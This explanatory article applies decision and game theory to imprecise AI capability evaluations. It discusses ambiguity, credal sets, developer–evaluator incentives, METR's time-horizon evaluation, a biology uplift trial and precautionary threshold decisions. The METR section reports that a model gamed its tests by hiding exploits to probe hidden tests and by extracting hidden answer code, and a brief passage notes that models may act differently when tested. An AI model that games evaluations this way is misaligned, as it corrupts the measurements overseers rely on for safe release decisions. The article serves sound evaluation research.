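# How AI developers and evaluators act strategically when capability evaluations are imprecise

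## Developers, evaluators and test results that do not give one number

Capability evaluations are tests of what an AI model can do. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, use these tests to learn whether a model could, for instance, help a person with little training make a biological weapon, or carry out a serious cyberattack. Under company policies, a model above a certain level of dangerous ability needs stronger safeguards before release. Often the tests produce only a range, or the testers conclude only that they cannot rule the ability out. Everyone involved knows beforehand that this may happen. Understanding how they act on that knowledge requires decision theory and game theory as much as the science of testing. No published theoretical model appears to cover the whole problem, and most of the formal results come from economics and statistics.

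The two main parties are the developer, the company that builds the model, and the evaluator, whoever tests the model and judges the result. The developer gains from release, while delay and extra safeguards cost it money. Unlike outsiders, it knows how it trained the model, what earlier versions could do, which tests it ran without reporting them, and how much effort its staff put into elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. The evaluator wants harmless models released and dangerous ones held back, and it can err in either direction. It sees only the test results and whatever the developer shares. In most formal models, the evaluator also decides on release and so acts as the regulator.

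A conflict of interest between developer and evaluator can exist inside one company. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, covers tests that developers run on their own models. The Forum recommends separating the staff who assess a model from the staff who build it, to make the assessment more objective.

### From a test result to a release decision

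A threshold is a value, fixed in advance, above which a rule requires additional safety measures. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish thresholds by what they measure. Compute thresholds count the computation used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes systemic risk in a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Risk thresholds limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly, as in American aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Capability thresholds fall between the two and specify what a model must not be able to do unless stronger safeguards are in place. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, but present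 estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

The developer first sets a threshold, defined as an ability that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help in building a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It then tests the model. If the model falls below the threshold, the developer can release it as usual. If the model reaches the threshold, some company frameworks prescribe particular safeguards, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

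The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways of testing, which differ in cost and in the strength of the evidence they provide. The cheapest compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already considered safe. If the new model is plainly weaker, this comparison may be enough. Otherwise, testers can test for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as a laboratory technique that a novice attacker would lack. In the most demanding method, which simulates a large part of the threat, novices attempt a sequence of steps with and without the model, and the testers compare success rates.

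When a model is near a capability threshold, a small difference in measured ability can greatly change what the developer must do. Koessler and colleagues note, as one drawback of risk thresholds, that they may reward artificially low risk estimates. The same reasoning applies to capability thresholds, since a developer that would find it burdensome to cross one has a reason to prefer a low score. Some rule also has to assign the burden of proof, which determines which side loses when the evidence falls on both sides of the threshold. Companies that have treated a threshold as crossed because they could not rule it out have placed that burden on the side arguing for release.

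### Risk and ambiguity

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that only some uncertainty, which he called risk, comes with numerical probabilities. Sceptics replied that the distinction had no practical effect, because anyone who bets consistently behaves as though they had probabilities in mind. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) proposed a bet to test this reply.

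An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. The player chooses first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, but no set of probabilities fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring I to II means that r is greater than b. Preferring IV to III means that b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r. The choices also violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. The two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, so the yellow column should not affect which one a person prefers.

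Ellsberg acknowledged that he relied on informal questioning and hypothetical choices. He found that a number of careful people, including Savage, kept to their choices after thinking them over. He explained that people respond not only to payoffs and their likelihoods but also to the quality of the information about those likelihoods. He called this third factor ambiguity and said it depends on the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information". In current usage, a decision-maker faces ambiguity when they cannot express their uncertainty as one probability distribution. Ellsberg expected ambiguity wherever evidence is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and gave the results of research and development as an example. He added that even a large amount of evidence does not remove ambiguity if its relevance is in doubt. This applies to a model that has answered thousands of benchmark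 questions when nobody has established how those questions relate to a real attack.

Some later experiments found the pattern of choices in the urn experiment less common than its reputation suggests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein also explain the pattern differently. In their account, people have learned that whoever proposes a bet may have arranged the odds, and they carry this suspicion into the laboratory. The suspicion is probably misplaced there, but an evaluator has better grounds for suspecting a developer, because the developer influences what evidence exists. An observer may find it hard to tell whether a cautious evaluator dislikes ambiguity or distrusts the developer.

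### A set of probabilities in place of one

A player facing Ellsberg's urn knows that red has probability 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 is split between black and yellow. If black has probability λ, yellow has probability 2/3 − λ, and λ can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The player's information is this whole family of distributions.

Theorists call such a family a credal set when it is closed and convex. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its distributions, and closed if it includes its boundary, which ensures that a worst case exists. Convexity is convenient, but two events can be independent under each of two distributions and not under their average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the set as a committee whose members each hold one exact opinion. An event's lower probability is the lowest probability that any member gives it, and its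 upper probability is the highest.

Suppose an imprecise evaluation leaves the evaluator believing that the probability that a threshold has been crossed lies between 0.05 and 0.40. This differs from a best guess of 0.2 with some scatter around it, because the evidence gives no reason to prefer 0.2 to 0.35. A set of probabilities, called a credal set, can also represent a difference between two states of knowledge that a single number does not distinguish. If a coin has been tossed a hundred times and landed heads about half the time, the probability of heads is close to 0.5. Symmetry suggests 0.5 for an untossed coin too, but a credal set can give it the whole range from 0 to 1. The width of the range is still not a dependable measure of how much evidence there is. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other supply more evidence than no witness, but may leave the range just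 as wide.

New evidence normally changes the set one distribution at a time, by Bayes' rule. Let p be a member's prior probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Let e₁ be the probability of the observed test result if it has, and e₀ the probability of the same result if it has not. The posterior is

p′ = e₁p / (e₁p + e₀(1 − p)).

If a low score is four times as likely from a model below the threshold as from one above it, observing a low score moves the range from 0.05 to 0.40 down to roughly 0.01 to 0.14. The evidence has lowered and narrowed the range, as one would hope.

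Testing does not always narrow the range of probabilities. In the formula, p′ is 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1, and it takes every value in between as p varies. An evaluator who starts with the full range from 0 to 1 therefore ends with the full range, whatever the test result, unless that result is impossible under one of the two hypotheses. Philosophers call this belief inertia. To avoid it, somebody has to exclude the extremes before testing begins, on grounds other than the test.

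Evidence can even widen a range of probabilities, an effect called dilation. Suppose a friend takes a fair coin and a statement you know nothing about. The friend writes the statement on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and hides which side is heads. The coin is tossed and lands with the statement facing up. It has landed heads exactly if the statement is true, so the probability of heads, which was 1/2, now ranges from 0 to 1. Something similar can happen when an evaluator learns of a low score without knowing whether the model lacked the ability, refused the task or received too little elicitation. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, treat the difficulties of updating each distribution in a set separately as well known, and propose giving each one a weight.

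### Rules for choosing

When an evaluator has a set of probability distributions instead of one, each action has a range of expected payoffs. If the ranges of two actions overlap, it may be that neither is better under every distribution. In that case, the evaluator needs another rule to choose between them.

The payoff of action a is u(a, s) if the true state of the world is s. Its expected payoff under the distribution p is U(a, p), the sum of p(s)u(a, s) over all states. The credal set is C. Every rule below selects the action with the highest score, except minimax regret, which selects the one with the lowest.

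| Rule | Score of action a | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | U(a, p), for a single p | Settle on one distribution and take the average payoff |
| Maxmin | min over p in C of U(a, p) | Judge an action by its worst expected payoff |
| Alpha-maxmin | α · min U(a, p) + (1 − α) · max U(a, p), both over p in C | Mix the worst and the best expected payoff, with weight α on the worst |
| Minimax regret | max over p in C of [max over b of U(b, p) − U(a, p)] | Keep the largest shortfall from the best available action b as small as possible |
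| Smooth ambiguity aversion | sum over p of μ(p) · φ(U(a, p)) | Average across distributions, and mark down actions whose expected payoff varies between them |

**Expected utility** is the standard theory, but it cannot produce the choices people commonly make with Ellsberg's urn. Ellsberg observed that people who hold to the theory when the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities tend to assign equal ones. The result then depends on which quantity they spread the probabilities over. A belief spread evenly over the time a model needs for a task is not spread evenly over its speed, though both describe the same ability.

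**Maxmin** reproduces the common choices. If a win counts as 1, the bet on red is worth 1/3 under every distribution, while the bet on black is worth 0 in the worst case. The bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3 in the worst case, and the bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3 under every distribution. An older rule that compares only worst payoffs, without probabilities, does not reproduce these choices, because each of the four bets can pay nothing. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proved which patterns of preference correspond to maxmin over a closed and convex set of distributions. One of their two distinctive conditions, uncertainty aversion, requires that someone who is indifferent between two options does not consider a random mixture of them worse than either. The other, certainty-independence, requires that mixing both options with the same sure outcome leaves their ranking unchanged.

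Critics find maxmin too pessimistic, and it can lead to poor choices over a series of decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga considered two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Anyone who applies maxmin to each bet separately sees a worst case of −10 and declines both, although taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga concluded that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid declining both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that others found such a rule, and Elga conceded the point in an erratum. The example still counts against an evaluator who judges decisions separately when their risks offset one another.

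**Alpha-maxmin** goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, whose original criterion mixed the worst and best payoffs without using probabilities. Over a credal set, the bet on black is worth (1 − α) · 2/3, which is less than the 1/3 for red exactly when α exceeds one half. The second pair of bets gives the same condition. When α is 1, the rule is maxmin. Its weakness is that α is hard to observe, because in general we cannot separate how pessimistic a person is from how wide their credal set is by looking at their choices.

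**Minimax regret** comes from Savage, who compared actions state by state without using probabilities. In the version above, the bets on red and on black each have a largest shortfall of 1/3, so the rule ranks them equally, and it also ranks the second pair equally. Payoffs that two actions have in common cancel out. The rule is attractive to an evaluator because it includes the loss from blocking a harmless model as well as the loss from releasing a dangerous one. But regret is measured against the best available action, so adding an option such as release to a few selected customers can reverse the ranking of full release and refusal, even if the evaluator never takes the new option. Some variants compute regret in each state first and then average it, and these can rank the same actions differently.

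**Smooth ambiguity aversion** is the most recent of these rules. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) gives the decision-maker a second layer of belief, μ, which measures how plausible each distribution is. A function φ describes the decision-maker's attitude to not knowing which distribution is right. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected utility with an averaged probability, but if φ is concave, which means it flattens as payoffs rise, the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity. Suppose a player spreads μ evenly over all values of λ in the urn, so that red and black both win with an average probability of 1/3. If φ is the square root, red scores 0.58 and black 0.54, and the player bets on red.

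Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji object that maxmin's set of distributions mixes what a person knows with how much ambiguity bothers them, so an evaluator with a wide set may be badly informed or merely cautious. Their own model separates the two, and approaches maxmin as ambiguity aversion grows without limit. An earlier version of their paper (2002) gives the example of a manager whose experts disagree about a venture's chances and who has some opinion of each expert's credibility. An evaluator with a panel of biosecurity specialists may be in that position. An evaluator whose tests yield only a lower and an upper bound has no basis for constructing μ, which the model requires.

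All five rules are general theories of choice, and none of these results was proved for AI evaluation.

### Private information, commitment and equilibrium

A developer who knows the evaluator's decision rule will adapt to it. Suppose the evaluator views release less favorably the more probable it is that the model has crossed the threshold. Under maxmin, the case for release then depends only on the upper end of the probability range, so the developer gains from evidence that lowers it. Under alpha-maxmin or minimax regret, the lower end can matter too. The evaluator's choice of rule therefore affects which evidence developers will want to produce.

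In game theory, private information is what one party knows and the other cannot readily check, such as how much effort a developer spent on elicitation. A best response is the strategy that serves a party best, given what the other party does. In an equilibrium, every party's strategy is a best response to the others', so no party gains by changing only its own strategy. Under ambiguity, which strategy is best depends on a party's credal set and decision rule, and the developer and the evaluator may differ in both.

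An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. Suppose an evaluator refuses every model. Developers then have no reason to pay for careful tests, and without them, refusing every model may be the evaluator's best response. Both sides might prefer thorough tests and occasional approval, but neither can bring that about alone.

A party can change this by committing to a decision rule, which means announcing the rule in advance and being bound by it. Without commitment, an evaluator may threaten to reject any model submitted with weak evidence, but when a promising one is submitted, approving it may seem better than further delay. A developer who foresees this will not spend money on strong evidence. A binding rule makes the threat credible, but it also forces the evaluator to make some decisions it will regret. A company's published safety framework is a weaker commitment because the company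 can usually revise it.

The players in this game are developers, outside testers and regulators. A separate literature treats the tested AI system itself as a strategic player that may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) analyse simple games of that kind in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*.

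## Two evaluations that left the answer open, and what tests can bound

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimates of the longest task the model could handle ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how one scores the runs in which the model cheated. A randomised trial published four months earlier tested whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. It found no significant effect but could not rule out a large one. For different reasons, neither evaluation settled whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

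### Three ways to score a model that cheats

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its suite contains over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a method the task forbids, to get a better result. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

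| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The intervals express sampling error. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) explain that the standard errors in METR's earlier work reflect the fact that a different selection of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different result. The 2026 intervals are best read the same way. More tasks of the same kind would narrow each interval but would not show which row of the table to use.

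Each row depends on an assumption untested by the data. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model could not do the task honestly, when it may only have found a shortcut. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding the exploit is also an ability, and perhaps the more relevant one for a threshold on cyberattacks. Dropping the run assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, which is doubtful here because it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

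Suppose a hypothetical policy required stronger safeguards above a horizon of 100 hours. If we loosely read each estimate as a probability distribution centered on the point estimate, the probability that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds 100 hours is below 2.5% when cheating counts as failure, about 45% when runs with cheating are dropped, and more than half when cheating counts as success. Nobody has an agreed probability for the three scoring rules, so the evaluator faces ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense, in addition to the ordinary risk under each rule. An evaluator who applies the maxmin rule to all three must act on the highest probability, while one who rejects the last scoring rule as absurd acts on 45%. The decision about which scoring rules to take seriously matters more here than the sampling error.

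METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, so it used other evidence to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It concluded that the model did not, because benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This inference is reasonable, but part of the evidence came from the developer. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which gives whoever writes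 them some influence over the estimate.

METR had less trouble evaluating earlier models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it reported a single range of 75 to 350 minutes around a point estimate of 2 hours and 42 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step along the existing trend. The range was wide but still usable for a decision. By early 2026, the tests were becoming too easy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The method needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't, and this model solved some of the hardest in the suite.

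In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Results on judgment were weaker, and when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks let evaluators test more capable models, but evaluators still have to decide how to score a run that exploits a bug. Open-ended tasks add another choice, because someone has to judge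 the answers and judges can disagree.

### A trial with too few successes

The biology trial had clear criteria for success, but few participants met them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

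The primary endpoint, the outcome the researchers had named in advance as decisive, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants (5.2%) with language models completed all three, as did five of the 76 (6.6%) with the internet only. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would be with the internet only, or more than doubling it.

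The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. Given how few people succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Finding no significant difference in such a trial is therefore weak evidence that no difference exists.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimate that language models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. Other results also lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked.

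Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards once a model doubles a novice's chance of success. A lognormal curve fitted to the pooled range gives about a 13% probability that the effect is at least twofold, and about 1% that it is at least threefold. The decision then depends on where the policy places the burden of proof. An evaluator can't clear the models if that requires 95% confidence that the effect is below twofold, but also can't restrict them if that requires 95% confidence that there is any effect at all.

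The trial gave a single probability, 13%, which METR could not do for GPT-5.6 Sol. But that figure applies to the models and people in the trial, and a regulator usually has to decide about a newer model and a more determined user. Participants had received four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. Practised users might gain more, although heavier use did not predict success in cell culture. Hong and colleagues also point to newer, specialised biology systems, and caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. On the other hand, the trial may have been easier than a real attempt, because participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they performed the steps separately. No one has probabilities for how much these differences would change the result, so applying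 the trial to another case brings back the ambiguity.

The trial also had a link to industry through the Frontier Model Forum, one of its two funders. The funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

### Why tests bound ability from below

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. Suppose we could put ability on a single scale, with c for the model's full ability and m for the ability it displays in the test. Then

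m = c − g, where g ≥ 0

and g is the shortfall from imperfect elicitation. Whatever g is, c is at least m. To conclude that c is below some limit, one needs a limit on g, and the test result doesn't supply one.

A test result can fall far short of what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of software vulnerabilities. Another team then built better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A regulator who had taken 5% as the model's upper limit would have been badly wrong.

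*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inferring that a model lacks a dangerous ability requires at least three assumptions. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant way to cause harm. The test tasks must be necessary steps towards that harm, so that a model that fails them could not cause it by another route. Elicitation must also be adequate. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. This puts the burden of proof on the developer whenever a safety argument relies on a model failing a test.

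Barnett and Thiergart argue that current methods cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do. Many decisions need only a weaker limit. If the concern is misuse, the evaluator only has to draw out as much ability as an attacker could, which Barnett and Thiergart accept is possible in principle. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning or access to a model without safety training. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. But such a limit holds only for a given class of attacker, and it fails if someone steals the model's weights and can work on them freely. The comparison with human attackers also doesn't help when the concern is that a model might act harmfully on its own, because the model may use abilities that no human has managed to elicit.

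The lower bound also requires an assumption, that the model passed the tasks as intended. Barnett and Thiergart treat a completed task as conclusive, but passing a coding task by reading the hidden answer does not show that a model can write the code. METR's figure of over 270 hours would be a lower bound on ability only if every pass were genuine.

### How late a test may catch a crossing

Bova and colleagues turn the lower bound into a mathematical model with four parts. They ask how likely a set of tests is to miss an AI system that has crossed a threshold, and how late the tests catch it if they do.

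1. Danger lies on a single scale, and each test looks for a particular level of it. The system's true level is y, which nobody observes.
2. A function r(u) gives the sensitivity of testing at each level u. It is high where the tests are many and good, and low where they are few or poor.
3. Tests for levels above y always fail, so there are no false alarms.
4. The estimate ŷ is the highest level that any test detects.

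The estimate is at or below some level x only if every test between x and y has missed. The probability of that is

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

If sensitivity is a constant k, the probability of missing that the system has passed a threshold y* is exp(−k(y − y*)). It shrinks as the system moves further past the threshold. The estimate falls short of the true level by an average that approaches 1/k. (Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but their own formula makes it negative, an underestimate.)

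Their examples use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and danger rises by one level per period. They show the sensitivities only in a graph, but values of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. In two of the examples, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, as would happen if nobody had funded harder tests.

| Sensitivity of testing | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average lag when detected, in periods |
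|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | close to 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 throughout | just under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | about 0.1 | just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.27 |

The average lag is shorter in the last row than in the second, although the testing is worse. This is because the average covers only detected crossings, and sparse tests above level 6 detect few of the late ones. A regulator who looked only at past delays would therefore think the testing was better than it is.

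Suppose an evaluator gives a probability between 0.05 and 0.40 that a system has crossed the threshold, and that a system which has crossed it is at level 10. If the tests detect nothing above the threshold, Bayes' rule lowers the range to between 0.004 and 0.05 when sensitivity is 0.5 throughout, but only to between 0.02 and 0.21 with the patchy tests of the last row. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of tests they have can only narrow the range to between 0.004 and 0.21. The tests are also most likely to miss a system that is just past the threshold, where the decision is closest. Tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 would fail 78% of the time to detect that a system at level 5.5 has crossed it.

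Competition affects how much developers spend on tests. Being first to market brings users, who attract more users, so a rival's expected release date acts as a deadline for testing. Bova and colleagues therefore expect that, without third-party evaluation, developers will invest less and less in new tests as systems improve. In their simulation, early investment keeps the estimates accurate for a while, and the underestimate even shrinks, so observers may believe that they understand the danger well. Once the systems outgrow the tests, sensitivity collapses, the underestimate jumps just past the threshold, and the chance of detecting the crossing becomes very small.

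Bova and colleagues assume in this simulation that investment declines, and they support the assumption with earlier models of technology races. They do not derive the decline from the choices of a developer who weighs the benefit of a precise test against its cost. Their result therefore describes what happens if developers cut back, but not when they would do so.

The model is also difficult to apply to real evaluations. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot infer sensitivities from published results, and that real tests do raise false alarms, such as when a cheating run counts as a success. They leave an estimator for upper bounds to future work. They advise dividing a limited budget between tests just above the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. Testing only near the current level lets the underestimate grow, while testing only at a distant threshold gives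 little warning that systems are approaching it.

### When an evaluator's estimate is accurate

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks when an evaluator can trust a test whose questions the developer may already have seen. The theory is about predictors, which are programs that assign answers to inputs. A predictor's score is its average loss, such as its error rate, over the inputs it will receive in use, so a lower score is better. The score does not measure dangerous capability.

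Let s(f) be the true score of a predictor f, E the evaluator's estimate from n test examples, and e(n) the permitted error. Talwar imposes two conditions, both on average over random draws of the examples:

- **Completeness:** the largest value of E − s(f), over all predictors f, is at most e(n). The estimate does not make any predictor look much worse than it is.
- **Soundness:** the smallest value of E − s(f), over all predictors f, is at least −e(n). The estimate does not make any predictor look much better than it is.

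The conditions protect the evaluator against a developer who trains on the test because they cover all predictors, including any the developer builds after seeing the examples. Talwar calls a score evaluable if the permitted error shrinks to zero as n grows. In a stronger version, soundness must hold even if the evaluator's assumptions about the data are false. If they are false, the estimate may be too cautious to be useful, but it will not falsely reassure the evaluator.

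Talwar proves that an evaluator who sees only the predictor's answers to the shared examples can meet the conditions only if a fairly small number of inputs make up nearly all of what the predictor will meet. If two predictors answer every test example correctly, but one is right on all other inputs and the other is wrong, their test results are identical and no evaluator can tell them apart. The difference is harmless only if inputs outside the test are rare. Spoken English comes close to meeting this requirement, since 10,000 words make up nearly 93% of all word occurrences in one large collection of online text, and an evaluator could test a text-to-speech system on a moderate number of words. Fresh labelled examples remove the problem, and for some classes of problem fresh unlabelled examples and further queries to the predictor are enough.

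The proof does not apply directly to capability thresholds, because a score averages over typical inputs, while a dangerous capability concerns the most a model can do, perhaps on a rare task and after much elicitation. By analogy, though, a regulator wants a claim that a model is below a threshold to be sound, meaning that the estimate must not understate the danger, even when the developer has prepared for the test. The estimator in Bova and colleagues' model does not meet this standard, because it usually understates the danger and never overstates it.

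## Thresholds treated as crossed because they could not be ruled out

A model can fail a test of an ability it has, so developers often cannot prove that a model is below a threshold. Between May 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly responded to this problem by adding stronger safeguards before concluding that a model needed them. Their own documents describe what evidence they had, who made the decisions and some of the drawbacks.

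### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model needs the third level, ASL-3, once it reaches a threshold called CBRN-3. Anthropic defines this as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for all its earlier models. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer clearly rule this out and needed more detailed study to settle the question.

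The evidence included proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the steps of making a weapon. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of them than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, but that didn't show it had reached the threshold.

In the run-up to Opus 4's release, Anthropic itself chose to apply ASL-3, a higher standard than it was sure the model required, which its policy allowed. ASL-3 makes a model's weights harder to steal and limits the model's help with such weapons. Anthropic wanted these protections ready before they became necessary, and expected to improve them with practice. The decision also let it release Opus 4 without finishing the evaluation. A conclusive test takes time, so a developer in a hurry may prefer to add safeguards.

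The policy was stricter about the next level up, requiring Anthropic to rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. Anthropic reported that it had done so.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that is High in biology or cybersecurity. For a Critical model, it needs safeguards even during development. A model is High in biology if it gives novices enough help, beyond what tools available in 2021 offered, to create a known biological or chemical threat.

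In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classifies it as High in biology as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that it had reached the threshold. The results were mixed:

- It scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42%.
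- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.
- On 15 hard virology questions it did no better than o3.
- Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help people with laboratory experience a great deal, but that novices would still need practical skills. Its mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

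OpenAI based its decision more on the trend than on any one result. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together put a model over it. This precaution is sensible because an evaluator who compared each model only with the previous one, and cleared it whenever the gain was small, could keep clearing models long after they had crossed the threshold.

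OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, made the recommendation. Under the framework, the company's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, added a two-stage monitor that checks all its traffic, and set up a process for banning users. On deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught 84% of the content it was meant to stop, but about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes block safe uses. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said the company could not be sure that the agent enabled severe harm, but that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

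OpenAI used almost the same wording a month later, when it classified GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology. This approach began as a precaution for one product, but by February 2026 it had become OpenAI's default for new models.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is High in this area if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

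According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It used one test for each skill. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for a model to be High, but not sufficient, because the tests are easier than real attacks. For example, the simulated network has no defenders who might notice an intruder. When a model passes all three, OpenAI therefore concludes that it cannot rule out High cyber capability.

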